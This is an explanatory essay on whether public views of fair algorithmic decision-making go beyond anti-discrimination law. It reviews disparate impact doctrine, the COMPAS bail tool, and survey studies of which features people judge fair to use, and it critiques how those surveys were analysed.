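# Does public opinion on algorithmic fairness go beyond anti-discrimination norms?

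## What does anti-discrimination law stop an algorithm from using?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer programs that score or sort people do so fairly. Banks use such programs to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to screen job applications, and many American states and localities use COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool, to estimate who will reoffend. A data scientist usually builds the program from past cases. A loan program, for example, finds patterns in the records of earlier borrowers, including who repaid, and applies them to new applicants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the debate is about fairness in the ordinary sense rather than a technical one, and people disagree about what is fair in that sense too.

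Anti-discrimination law forbids or limits decisions based on a short list of traits, such as race, sex and age. Since 2018, researchers have been asking members of the public which information an algorithm may fairly use, and many respondents object to information outside that list, including school grades and grocery purchases. They may be worried that using it leads indirectly to discrimination, or they may be worried about something else. Telling which requires knowing what discrimination law covers.

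### The parts of a loan decision

Suppose a lender trains a program on ten years of past loans. The program uses each applicant's income, existing debts, repayment history and postcode. Each of these is a *feature*, a piece of information about a person that an algorithm takes as input.

The lender's files also have a column for race. Race is a *protected trait*, a characteristic that anti-discrimination law names. The column that records it is a *sensitive attribute*. The distinction matters because deleting the column doesn't change the applicants' races or where they live.

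A *proxy* is a feature that is not itself a protected trait but correlates with one. Postcode is a proxy for race where people of different races tend to live in different districts. Calling a feature a proxy implies nothing about anyone's motives. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about when a correlated feature should count morally as a stand-in for the trait, but correlation alone makes it a proxy in the statistical sense.

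Which traits are protected depends on the statute. The main one for loans in the United States is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As reproduced on the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page, it bars creditors from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from a public assistance programme. Public assistance differs from the other entries because it describes a source of income rather than a personal trait. The list omits disability, which American employment law protects. It also omits income itself, debts, schooling and shopping habits.

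### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. The first, *disparate treatment*, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A lender does this if it demands a higher income from Black applicants than from white ones, or if it excludes certain postcodes in order to keep Black applicants out. The corresponding term in European law is *direct discrimination*.

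*Disparate impact* requires no such purpose. It arises when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others and the person applying the rule can't sufficiently justify it. European law has a similar but not identical concept, *indirect discrimination*. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, for example, a neutral-looking rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

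The outcome of a disparate impact case depends on whether the challenged practice can be justified. For hiring tools, Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, reduces this to whether the tool measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

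### A lender that deletes race and keeps postcode

Suppose the lender now deletes the race column and retrains the program. For simplicity, suppose also that the town has northern and southern postcodes, and that the retrained program approves 70% of applicants from the north and 30% from the south. Within each area, it approves both racial groups at the same rate. A thousand people from each racial group apply.

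| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Northern applicants (70% approved) | 750, of whom 525 approved | 300, of whom 210 approved |
| Southern applicants (30% approved) | 250, of whom 75 approved | 700, of whom 210 approved |
| All applicants | 1,000, of whom 600 approved (60%) | 1,000, of whom 420 approved (42%) |

Two neighbours of different races have the same chance of a loan, but the lender approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, only because the groups live in different places. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7.

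The best-known benchmark for such a ratio is the four-fifths guideline, which the EEOC (1978) and other federal agencies adopted in their rules on employee selection. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard that as evidence of "adverse impact". Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so the lender would have to approve 60 more people from group B to meet the guideline.

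However, a ratio of 0.7 does not settle whether anyone broke the law, because the word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. The guidelines let agencies discount gaps that rest on small numbers. If only ten people from each group applied and the lender approved six and four, the ratio would be about 0.67, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 0.83. The guidelines also let agencies count a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Approval rates of 60% and 51% give a ratio of 0.85, which is above the threshold, but with ten thousand applicants in each group, chance could hardly produce that gap.

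Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer validates it, for instance with data showing that it predicts important parts of job performance. The employer should also look for alternatives and, where two procedures serve its purpose about equally well, use the one with less adverse impact. If the same rules applied to the loan, the lender would have to show that postcode helps predict repayment, and it would have trouble defending its use if a model without postcode predicted repayment as well and narrowed the gap.

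Calculating the ratio requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, so under the guidelines, employers should keep records by sex, race and ethnic group. A lender could similarly keep race data out of the model and use it only to check the results.

The guideline covers employment decisions such as hiring and promotion, so it does not itself govern loans. It also leaves out age and disability, and the EEOC plans to rescind it, according to the National Law Review. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the credit act, announced on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002* that an April 2026 rule removed the "effects test" and denied that the act recognises disparate-impact liability. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a current court challenge to that position. The example therefore shows how lawyers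 reason about disparate impact, but it is a poor guide to what the credit act currently requires of American lenders.

### What the law leaves free

Suppose the lender adds the last digit of each applicant's phone number as a feature. It also buys each applicant's address history from a data broker, who mixes up people with the same name about a quarter of the time, and a record of each applicant's groceries. Assume that none of this is connected with race, sex or another protected trait, so approval rates stay level between groups.

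Anti-discrimination law lets a lender use a feature that is irrelevant, unreliable or intrusive, as long as the feature is neither a protected trait nor a source of unjustified group disparity. Applicants have an obvious grievance if they are denied a loan because their phone number ends in 7, because their file includes a namesake's records, or because of shopping habits they consider private, but they have no case under anti-discrimination law on these grounds alone. The lender has to defend a feature's relevance only once a disparity has appeared.

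Anti-discrimination law bars a lender from using a protected trait such as race, even if that trait turned out to predict repayment very well.

In practice, the law leaves algorithms free to use fewer features than the example suggests, because few features are perfectly balanced between groups. Grocery purchases, for instance, probably vary with religion and national origin. But an imbalance has to be large enough to count, and a lender can readily defend a feature that predicts repayment. Under the hiring guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies will not usually examine the components of a selection process individually if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. A feature that hurts a group can therefore escape their attention if another feature offsets the harm. There are exceptions, for instance where courts have found a particular requirement, such as height or a clean arrest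 record, unrelated to the job. The Supreme Court also held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that rejected applicants can still sue over a single component, though they too must show a disparity.

*Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, by the law professor Nachbar, argues that legal rules act as side constraints, which rule out certain conduct and leave people free to choose among the rest. The law therefore gives computer scientists no "fairness function" to maximise. Nachbar also argues that disparate outcomes are in themselves generally irrelevant in law, because nearly every anti-discrimination regime requires an inquiry into purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the weight the 1978 guidelines put on selection rates, although they too let an employer keep a procedure that produces unequal results if the justification is good enough. On either reading, discrimination law imposes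 no general duty to use sensible or decent information. Other laws, including privacy law, restrict the use of some information.

### Four standards for a fair algorithm

Researchers who design or assess these programs have standards of their own, which overlap with the law only in part.

*Blindness*, also called "fairness through unawareness" or "anti-classification", is the rule that an algorithm may not use sensitive attributes. The lender satisfied this rule by deleting the race column, regardless of what other data it kept.

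A *group criterion* compares outcomes or error rates between groups defined by a sensitive attribute. One version requires equal approval rates and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, resembles disparate impact. Another requires that the lender wrongly refuse the same share of good borrowers in each group. A third requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group.

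*Individual fairness* requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. In the usual formal version, the scores of any two applicants *x* and *y* may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants: |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*). Here *s* is the score, and someone has to choose *d*, the measure of how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for lending.

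*Process fairness* is fairness judged by the features a decision uses, not by its outcomes. Someone applying this standard can object to the phone-number digit before the lender has approved or refused anyone.

Joel Feinberg, whom the encyclopedia quotes, distinguished cases where what a person is due depends on how others fare from cases where it doesn't. A discrimination complaint is comparative, because the applicant points to another person or group that did better. An applicant who complains that the lender used a file full of mistakes needs no comparison, and the complaint would be just as good if the lender had used equally bad files for everybody. Some scholars prefer to call this second kind of wrong "injustice" and keep "unfairness" for the comparative kind, but survey respondents may call both unfair.

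### What people think fair and what is fair

Surveys can measure what people think is fair, but the popularity of a view doesn't settle whether it is right. Large majorities of Americans once disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and they were wrong. Basing a recommendation on a survey therefore requires a further premise, for instance that a public body owes some deference to the views of the people it governs, or that widely shared moral judgements are evidence of moral truth.

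Philosophers also move between the two questions. The encyclopedia discusses Benjamin Eva's proposal that a group's average risk score should track how often the predicted event occurs in that group. Eva rests part of the case on a "natural intuition" that if one group is riskier than another, giving both the same scores is unfair. The encyclopedia replies that this intuition may not be so universal. Everyone at an airport has their bags scanned, although passengers don't all pose the same risk, and people tend to see the uniform treatment as fair. A survey can measure how many people share an intuition, but whether the intuition is correct is a separate question.

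One of the three descriptive claims in dispute is that people object to features for reasons other than discrimination. Evidence for this claim has to show why respondents object, not just that they dislike a feature that anti-discrimination law doesn't list, because someone who objects to the use of postcode may well be thinking about race.

If anti-discrimination law reflects a public consensus about which traits are off limits, people should agree strongly about protected traits and noticeably less about what the law permits.

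The remaining claim is that the public wants blindness, which a lender can provide by deleting the race column from its data. Whether this is true depends on how people feel about the lender using race and about it using the rest of the data.

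## Do people call features unfair when no protected trait is named?

The claim that public concern about algorithms goes beyond discrimination comes largely from one survey. In autumn 2017, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues asked Americans whether a program that advises judges on bail may fairly use ten kinds of information about a defendant (*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2018). None was a protected trait, yet in the sample for which the researchers published detailed results, most people objected to five of them. The researchers concluded that people's concerns "extend far beyond discrimination". Others have since run similar surveys, and *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, counted six studies of which features people think fair. A more recent review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), repeats the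 2018 conclusion.

### COMPAS

The program in the survey was COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed. According to *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, COMPAS scores come from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used the scores when deciding whether to release defendants on bail before trial.

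ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. But one of its founders, Tim Brennan, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate. By his account, a questionnaire that never mentions race may still contain proxies for it.

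COMPAS produces several scores, and most of the questions affect only some of them. Northpointe's (2011) practitioner guide lists five inputs to the score for violent reoffending: history of violence, history of breaking the terms of supervision, problems with work and education, current age, and age at first arrest. A separate score predicts whether a defendant awaiting trial will miss a court date or be arrested for a new felony. *COMPAS Pretrial Case Manager*, a profile of the tool by the US government's Bureau of Justice Assistance, also describes a short pretrial version with 12 items.

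In their lecture slides *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues say that the questionnaire contains no questions about sensitive features. That is true of race, but age counts towards the violence score, and their own survey lists age among the legally protected traits. Age was not one of the ten features that respondents judged.

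### The bail scenario

Respondents read that judges in Broward County had started using a computer program to help them decide which defendants to release on bail. For each of ten features, presented in random order, they read that the program used this kind of information and saw a sample question from the COMPAS questionnaire. They then rated the statement that it is fair to use this information to determine whether a person can be released, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers counted ratings of 1 to 3 as "unfair", 4 as neutral and 5 to 7 as "fair".

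The researchers recruited two samples to offset each other's weaknesses. The first was 196 workers with a record of reliable work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Such workers tend to answer carefully, but they aren't typical Americans. In this sample, 57% were liberal and 51% had a degree. The second was 380 people whom a survey firm recruited to resemble the US population. In that sample, 37% were liberal and 32% had a degree, close to the national figures. Before the survey, the researchers watched five people think aloud as they answered the questions, and revised the wording until no new problems came up.

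The table gives the Mechanical Turk results. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Feature | Sample question, abridged | Unfair | Neutral | Fair | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Is the charge a misdemeanour or a felony? | 3% | 3% | 95% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | How often have you violated parole? | 3% | 3% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | Did you use hard drugs as a juvenile? | 24% | 7% | 68% | 0.28 |
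| Stability of work and housing | How often do you struggle to pay bills? | 29% | 9% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Personality | Can you "sweet talk" people? | 44% | 10% | 46% | 0.14 |
| Criminal attitudes | May a hungry person steal? | 51% | 9% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | Is there much crime where you live? | 64% | 7% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | How many of your friends have been arrested? | 67% | 7% | 26% | 0.27 |
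| Social life and free time | Do you often feel left out? | 70% | 7% | 23% | 0.29 |
| Education and school behaviour | What were your high school grades? | 71% | 8% | 21% | 0.29 |

Nearly everyone accepted the use of current charges and the defendant's own record. About two-thirds or more objected to each of neighbourhood safety, the records of family and friends, social life, and education. The only other feature that a majority objected to was criminal attitudes, and that majority was narrow, at 51%, or about 100 of the 196 workers. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about seven percentage points.

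The researchers describe the census-matched sample only briefly. Its members ranked the features similarly to the Mechanical Turk workers but agreed with each other less. They were also more inclined to call a feature fair, at least when they saw its qualities the same way the workers did. The finding that most people reject half of the features comes from a fairly liberal group of online workers, and the American public may well reject fewer.

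### How to calculate a consensus score

The last column of the table shows the *consensus score*, which is 1 when everybody gives the same answer and 0 when the answers are spread evenly. The calculation starts with Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who gave answer *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

With *k* possible answers, *H* can be at most log₂ *k*. Dividing by this maximum gives a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the consensus score:

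*C* = 1 − *H* / log₂ *k*.

For personality, 44% of the workers answered "unfair", 10% were neutral and 46% answered "fair". These shares contribute 0.521, 0.332 and 0.515 to the entropy, for a total of about 1.369. The maximum for three answers is log₂ 3, or about 1.585. The consensus score is one minus the ratio of the two, 1 − 0.864, or about 0.14.

The score is much lower than the share of workers who agree. Education scores only 0.29, although 71% of the workers gave the same verdict. The score also depends on how the researchers group the ratings. If each of the seven ratings counts as a separate answer, the score for current charges falls from 0.78 to 0.46, because people who agreed that using them is fair chose different ratings between 5 and 7. The score for personality falls to 0.02, which means that its ratings were spread almost evenly across the scale.

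### Eight possible reasons

Ratings alone don't show why people object to a feature, so the researchers proposed eight *latent properties*, drawn from law, philosophy and earlier research. These are qualities that a person attributes to a feature, and they may explain why that person calls its use fair or unfair.

| Latent property | What respondents rated | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
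| Reliability | Whether the information can be assessed reliably | Rules on admissible evidence |
| Relevance | Whether it is relevant to the decision | Rules on admissible evidence |
| Privacy | Whether it is private | The exclusion of evidence from illegal searches |
| Volitionality | Whether a person can change it by choice | Luck egalitarianism |
| Causes outcome | Whether it can cause someone to breach bail | Work on causal reasoning about fairness |
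| Causes vicious cycle | Whether using it can cause a vicious cycle | Research on cycles of crime and poverty |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | Whether using it can harm legally protected groups | Disparate impact |
| Caused by sensitive group membership | Whether belonging to a protected group can cause it | Indirect discrimination |

Luck egalitarianism is the view that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their bad luck. It would count against using a father's arrest record, since nobody chooses their father. Detaining people because their friends have criminal records could create a vicious cycle, since the friends of those detained would then know one more person with a record and look riskier themselves.

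Only the last two properties in the table concern discrimination. If respondents object to a feature because they think it is irrelevant or unreliable, that would support the claim that their concerns extend beyond it.

The researchers ran two pilots to test the list. In one, respondents rated the fairness of each feature and then picked their reasons from the eight properties or wrote in another. Respondents cited relevance in 74% of responses, reliability and causing the outcome in more than 40% each, and every property in at least 15%. Fewer than 3% of respondents chose "other", and most of what they wrote fitted one of the eight properties.

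In the other pilot, the researchers asked about the properties without mentioning fairness, to see whether a question about fairness would change how people describe a feature. The spread of property ratings was almost the same in the main survey, which included both kinds of question, so asking about fairness seems to have had little effect on it.

### Predicting who will call a feature fair

The researchers then tried to predict each fairness judgement from the same person's ratings of the eight properties. They used *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer. It gives each property a weight and adds up the weighted ratings:

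log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₈*x*₈.

Here *p* is the probability that the person calls the feature fair, *x*₁ to *x*₈ are the person's ratings of the properties, and the *b*s are numbers estimated from the data. The *odds* are *p* / (1 − *p*). If 20% of people call a feature fair, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or one to four.

The researchers fitted the model to a random half of the answers, tested it on the other half, and repeated this five times. They counted neutral ratings as "fair". The model predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk judgements correctly and 87% of those in the census-matched sample.

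Of the Mechanical Turk workers' 1,960 judgements, 1,125 were fair or neutral, so always guessing "fair" would be right 57% of the time. Guessing the majority answer for each feature ("fair" for current charges, "unfair" for school grades, and so on) would be right about 72% of the time, judging by the percentages in the ratings table. The model was right about 88% of the time without the feature as an input. That is a real improvement on 72%, though smaller than the jump from 57% suggests. The model did best on extreme ratings, getting only 1% of the 7s wrong, and much worse on mild ones, getting about a third of the 3s and 4s wrong.

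To compare the properties, the researchers fitted a version of the model to both samples together. This gives each property an *odds ratio*, the number that multiplies the odds of "fair" when a person rates the property one point higher and all else stays the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Latent property | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.47 | 2.32 to 2.63 |
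| Causes outcome | 1.29 | 1.21 to 1.37 |
| Reliability | 1.27 | 1.20 to 1.35 |
| Volitionality | 1.18 | 1.13 to 1.25 |
| Caused by sensitive group membership | 1.03 | 0.96 to 1.09 |
| Privacy | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | 0.95 | 0.89 to 1.02 |
| Causes vicious cycle | 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.90 |

Relevance matters most by a wide margin. If two people agree about everything except relevance, which one rates at 3 and the other at 6, the second person's odds of calling the feature fair are 2.47³, or about 15, times the first person's. If the first person has a 20% chance of calling it fair (odds of 0.25), the second has a 79% chance (odds of about 3.8).

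Only the two properties that concern discrimination had no statistically significant effect. The researchers inferred that respondents' considerations were mostly unrelated to discrimination, based on this result and the reasons people gave in the pilot.

### Did respondents really have something other than discrimination in mind?

The researchers base part of their argument on the list of features alone. They write that none of the ten directly records race or gender, so anti-discrimination law doesn't restrict their use, and people who object to them must have wider concerns. That doesn't follow, because disparate impact, where the law recognises it, can apply to neutral features. The researchers themselves took one of their eight properties from that doctrine. Someone who objects to neighbourhood data because it would hurt Black defendants is concerned about discrimination in the ordinary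 legal sense.

Perhaps half of the ten features could be proxies for race. The obvious candidates are neighbourhood, schooling, stability of work and housing, and the arrest records of friends and family. Jabri, who studied how the choice of variables affects defendants' risk scores, gives home location as an example of information that makes predictions only slightly more accurate but substantially widens the gaps between groups. Three of the five features that most workers rejected are among these possible proxies.

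The defendant's own criminal history belongs on it too. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* cites research showing that heavy reliance on criminal records inflates the scores of racial and ethnic minorities, because of how local police and prosecutors work. Yet 94% of the workers thought it was fair to use a defendant's criminal history. Either they didn't have this link in mind or they thought the relevance of a criminal record outweighed it, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

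The best evidence for a wider concern is that 70% of the workers objected to using information about a defendant's social life, such as whether the defendant often feels left out. This information has no obvious connection to race. It seems far more likely that most of them found the question intrusive or irrelevant than that they thought of a protected group, though some may have thought of one, such as people with a mental disability.

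The pilot offers weaker support than the 74% figure suggests, because it pools people's reasons for calling features fair with their reasons for calling them unfair. Someone who approves of using current charges will naturally say they are relevant, and has little reason to mention discrimination. To learn why people object, one would want the reasons for the "unfair" ratings alone, feature by feature.

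The regression has a similar problem, because an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Privacy and causing disparity have the same odds ratio, 0.95, but only privacy is significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.049, against 0.159 for disparity). That is weak grounds for concluding that people care about privacy and are indifferent to disparity. At the lower end of the interval for disparity, 0.89, going from 1 to 7 on the scale would halve the odds of "fair" (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). At the upper end, it would raise them slightly. Even a halving would be small compared with the effect of relevance, but it would mean that people weren't indifferent to disparity.

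Respondents also barely agreed on which features are related to protected groups. For both discrimination properties, the consensus score was below 0.2 for every feature. A person might care a great deal about racial disparity but not know whether a question about paying bills would cause it. If many respondents were guessing, their ratings are noisy, and this kind of noise usually pulls an estimated effect towards zero.

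Another problem is that the regression measures the effect of each property with the others held fixed. Suppose a respondent thinks a judge should not consider a defendant's neighbourhood, because doing so would penalise Black defendants for where they live. She might express this by rating neighbourhood as irrelevant to the decision, since "relevant" can mean more than "useful for prediction". She might also say that using it causes a vicious cycle. The regression would then attribute most of her objection to relevance and the vicious cycle rather than to disparity.

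Finally, nobody in this survey rated race or gender, so the results can't show how strongly people would have objected to a feature that was plainly about discrimination. In a companion study, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), the same group (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues) asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers about nine items in the Broward County records, including age, sex and race. Sex and race were among the features that the fewest workers thought fair.

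The workers in that study also said whether each feature would be fair to use if it made one group, such as African Americans, more likely than another to be wrongly predicted to reoffend. Significantly fewer people then called the features fair, which suggests that they were not indifferent to discrimination. But the question mentions false predictions, which people may dislike regardless of race, and it came right after the same question without the disparity, so workers may have guessed the expected answer. The researchers also discarded answers from the few workers, under 5%, who responded in ways they considered anomalous, such as calling a feature unfair at first and fair once it increased disparity. Discarding these answers makes the fall look slightly larger than it was.

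I take the two studies together to mean that people reject some features for reasons besides discrimination, and that they also care about discrimination when someone points it out to them.

### Do people disagree about facts or about values?

The researchers also tried to explain why respondents disagreed. They propose that a person first assesses a feature's latent properties and then weighs them to decide whether using the feature is fair. They argue that people differ mainly in their assessments and weigh the properties in much the same way.

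Suppose Ann and Ben are judging whether a program may consider a defendant's ability to sweet-talk people. Ann rates the feature's relevance at 6 and Ben rates it at 2. Even if both give relevance the same weight, Ann's odds of calling the feature fair are about 37 times Ben's (2.47⁴). If better evidence brought their relevance ratings closer, their fairness judgments should also converge. The researchers hope that data could settle many such questions, and that people who weigh the answers in the same way could then agree about fairness.

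Their main evidence is that a single model, with the same weights for everyone, correctly predicted at least 80% of the judgements for more than 85% of the Mechanical Turk workers. The consensus among the model's predictions for each feature also closely followed the real consensus. Because the weights are the same, the model's predictions for a feature can differ between people only if they rated the feature's properties differently.

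This argument assumes that people assess a feature before they judge its fairness, but they may do the reverse. Ben might call the question about sweet-talking irrelevant because he dislikes it. The model would then predict his verdict very well without explaining it. The pilot that left out fairness doesn't rule this out, because Ben can dislike a feature even if nobody asks him whether it's fair. The pilot shows only that asking about fairness hardly changes the overall spread of property ratings.

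The argument also needs the properties to be matters of fact. Whether a feature can cause someone to breach bail is a factual question, if a difficult one. It is less clear that relevance, which contributes most to the model, is a factual question too. Researchers could test this using current charges. Northpointe leaves the current offence out of its score for violent reoffending because its research found that the offence did little to predict such crimes in general. Current charges are, however, a common predictor of whether defendants will miss court or reoffend before trial. Researchers could tell respondents about Northpointe's finding and ask about a program that predicts only violent reoffending. If people still called current charges relevant, they would have to mean something other than predictive value by "relevant".

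People also seem to weigh the properties differently from one another. Members of the census-matched sample had 1.54 times the odds of calling a feature fair compared with Mechanical Turk workers who gave the same property ratings. If a worker had a 50% chance of saying "fair", a member of the other sample had about a 61% chance. This suggests that the two groups had different thresholds for fairness. Differences between individuals are harder to detect because each person judged only ten features, too few to estimate eight weights reliably.

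Comparing people by their politics provides a more direct test. In the companion study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told all the workers to assume that a feature increased disparity between groups. Very liberal workers lowered their opinion of the feature substantially more than very conservative ones did. Since everyone was given the same assumption, a difference in values is the natural explanation, though the two groups may also have had different ideas of how large the disparity would be.

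A later survey of 329 Americans, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022), found a different political divide. It used the same question wording for eight features, including race, gender and age. The average fairness rating rose by 0.24 points with each step from "very liberal" towards "very conservative" on a five-point scale, or about one point from end to end. Yet people across the political spectrum ranked the features in nearly the same order. Liberals may hold every feature to a stricter standard, or they may see all of them as less relevant and less reliable. The survey didn't cover latent properties such as relevance and reliability, so its results can't distinguish a disagreement about values from one about facts.

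## Do the findings hold outside bail, and what do people mean by relevant?

In the 2018 bail survey, relevance predicted people's fairness judgements far better than any other latent property, and the two properties about discrimination hardly helped predict them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not expect the same odds ratios to hold for other decisions. Whether the findings about bail carry over matters because criminal justice was the most common setting in the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, with eleven of the 39 studies.

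Albach and Wright (2021) extended the survey to five more kinds of decision in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*. They found that people reason about all six in much the same way, and that relevance alone predicts fairness judgements about as well as all eight properties together. How to interpret this depends on what respondents meant by "relevant". If they meant "useful for prediction", much of the public's concern beyond discrimination may be a wish for accurate decisions. If they meant something closer to "fair", the finding is partly circular.

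### Six decisions and 56 features

Albach's (2021) master's thesis, which has the same title, describes the study in full. Between November 2019 and June 2020, 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers took part in a series of surveys. In the main survey, 485 workers each judged one kind of decision, so about 80 people judged each kind.

| Decision | Program or practice behind it | Some of the features |
|---|---|---|
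| Bail | COMPAS | The same ten as in 2018 |
| Child protection: whether to investigate a tip | A screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Family's welfare history, earlier child-protection cases |
| Hospital care: who gets extra care to avoid readmission | PARR-30, which predicts readmission within 30 days | Age, race, health history |
| Insurance rates | Online quotes | Credit history, education |
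| Loans | Predictions of default | Income, gender, number of dependants |
| Unemployment aid | A Polish system from 2014 | Disability, skills, initiative |

The list has 56 features, counting a feature once for each decision it appears under. Unlike the 2018 list, it includes protected traits. Age and gender appear under four of the decisions, disability under unemployment aid, and race only under hospital care.

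The workers were not representative of the US population. Two-thirds were under 40, 59% were men, 68% were white, and 77% had some education after high school.

The thesis also describes a small pilot on whether people object to the information itself or to a computer using it. Fifty workers judged 16 features. Some read that a machine learning program used the information, and others read that a judge, doctor or other employee did. Their answers didn't differ significantly, but with so few people, only a large difference would have shown up.

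### Does a model of one decision predict judgements about another?

Albach left out neutral answers and trained the same type of model that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used in 2018 to predict whether a worker would call a feature fair or unfair. For bail, the model was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 90.5% in 2018. (The 88% they also reported counts neutral answers as "fair".) When Albach reran the analysis on the 2018 answers, it was right 90.9% of the time, so a difference in method doesn't explain the gap. The new answers seem to be noisier, perhaps because Mechanical Turk's workers had changed since 2018.

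Agreement about bail hardly changed from 2018. The consensus score for current charges was 0.79, up from 0.78, and the scores for the defendant's own record and for education were unchanged to two decimal places.

Albach then trained models on judgements about one type of decision, such as loans, and tested how well they predicted judgements about another, such as child protection.

| Decision to predict | Model trained on the same decision | Average of models trained on the other five |
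|---|---|---|
| Bail | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| Child protection | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| Hospital care | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| Insurance | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| Loans | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Unemployment aid | 77.7% | 77.4% |

Models trained on other decisions were right about 80% of the time, at most about two percentage points worse than models trained on the decision itself. A single model for all six decisions reached 82.0%. Albach concludes that people apply similar moral reasoning to all six. But if the predictions depend almost entirely on relevance, these results show little more than that people tend to call relevant features fair whatever the decision, which they would also do if they treated "relevant" as another word for "fair".

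### Agreement about age, gender and race

Respondents agreed about few features. Only 10 of the 56 had a consensus score above 0.5, five of which concerned loans, and 30 scored below 0.3. The appendix to the thesis gives the score for every feature, so readers can compare protected traits with the rest.

| Decision | Age | Gender | Race | Highest-scoring unprotected feature | Lowest-scoring unprotected feature |
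|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.23 | Health history, 0.76 | Place of residence, 0.09 |
| Insurance | 0.29 | 0.36 | – | Education, 0.27 | Employment status, 0.15 |
| Loans | 0.20 | 0.57 | – | Income, 0.90 | Number of dependants, 0.09 |
| Unemployment aid | 0.20 | 0.38 | – | Work history, 0.44 | Reason for wanting a job, 0.04 |

The last two columns leave out marital status and disability, which some laws protect. Disability scored 0.16 for unemployment aid, and marital and family status scored 0.08 for loans and 0.20 for insurance.

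Gender in loan decisions is the only protected trait among the ten features that scored above 0.5. The other nine include income, credit history and current charges, although one, a patient's history of major health conditions, overlaps with disability. Agreement about age was low throughout.

These scores measure how much people agreed, but not which answer they agreed on. For instance, a score of 0.57 results if 87% give one answer and the rest split almost evenly between the other two, whether the 87% said "fair" or "unfair". Presumably most workers accepted income and rejected gender, but the scores can't confirm this. The low score for race also doesn't mean that people were relaxed about its use. The question concerned extra medical care, which is a benefit, and some respondents may have thought that race matters medically. With about 80 people behind each score, small differences mean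 little.

### Relevance does nearly all the work

In the model with all eight properties, only relevance had a statistically significant effect for every decision. Whether the feature can cause the outcome had a significant effect for bail and hospital care, and no other property had a significant effect for any decision.

Albach then removed properties from the model to see how much worse it got. With relevance as its only input, the model often did as well as the full version or better. Extra inputs can make a model worse by leading it to learn chance patterns in the training data. Many of the other properties, used alone, barely beat a rule that always guesses the more common verdict. Among respondents as a whole, no combination of the other seven matched relevance alone for any of the six decisions. Albach found the same pattern in the 2018 answers.

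This seems to conflict with the reasons people give. In another pilot, 425 workers explained each verdict by ticking properties from the list. For every decision, at least 30% of the workers ticked each property at least once, including the two about discrimination.

The two results are compatible because people could tick several boxes. For example, a worker who objects to using education to set insurance rates might tick "not relevant", "private" and "can have negative effects on protected groups". If people who tick the last two almost always tick "not relevant" as well, knowing their views on privacy and disparity adds little to a prediction that already uses relevance, even though those views may be part of why they object.

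### Does "relevant" mean accurate or fair?

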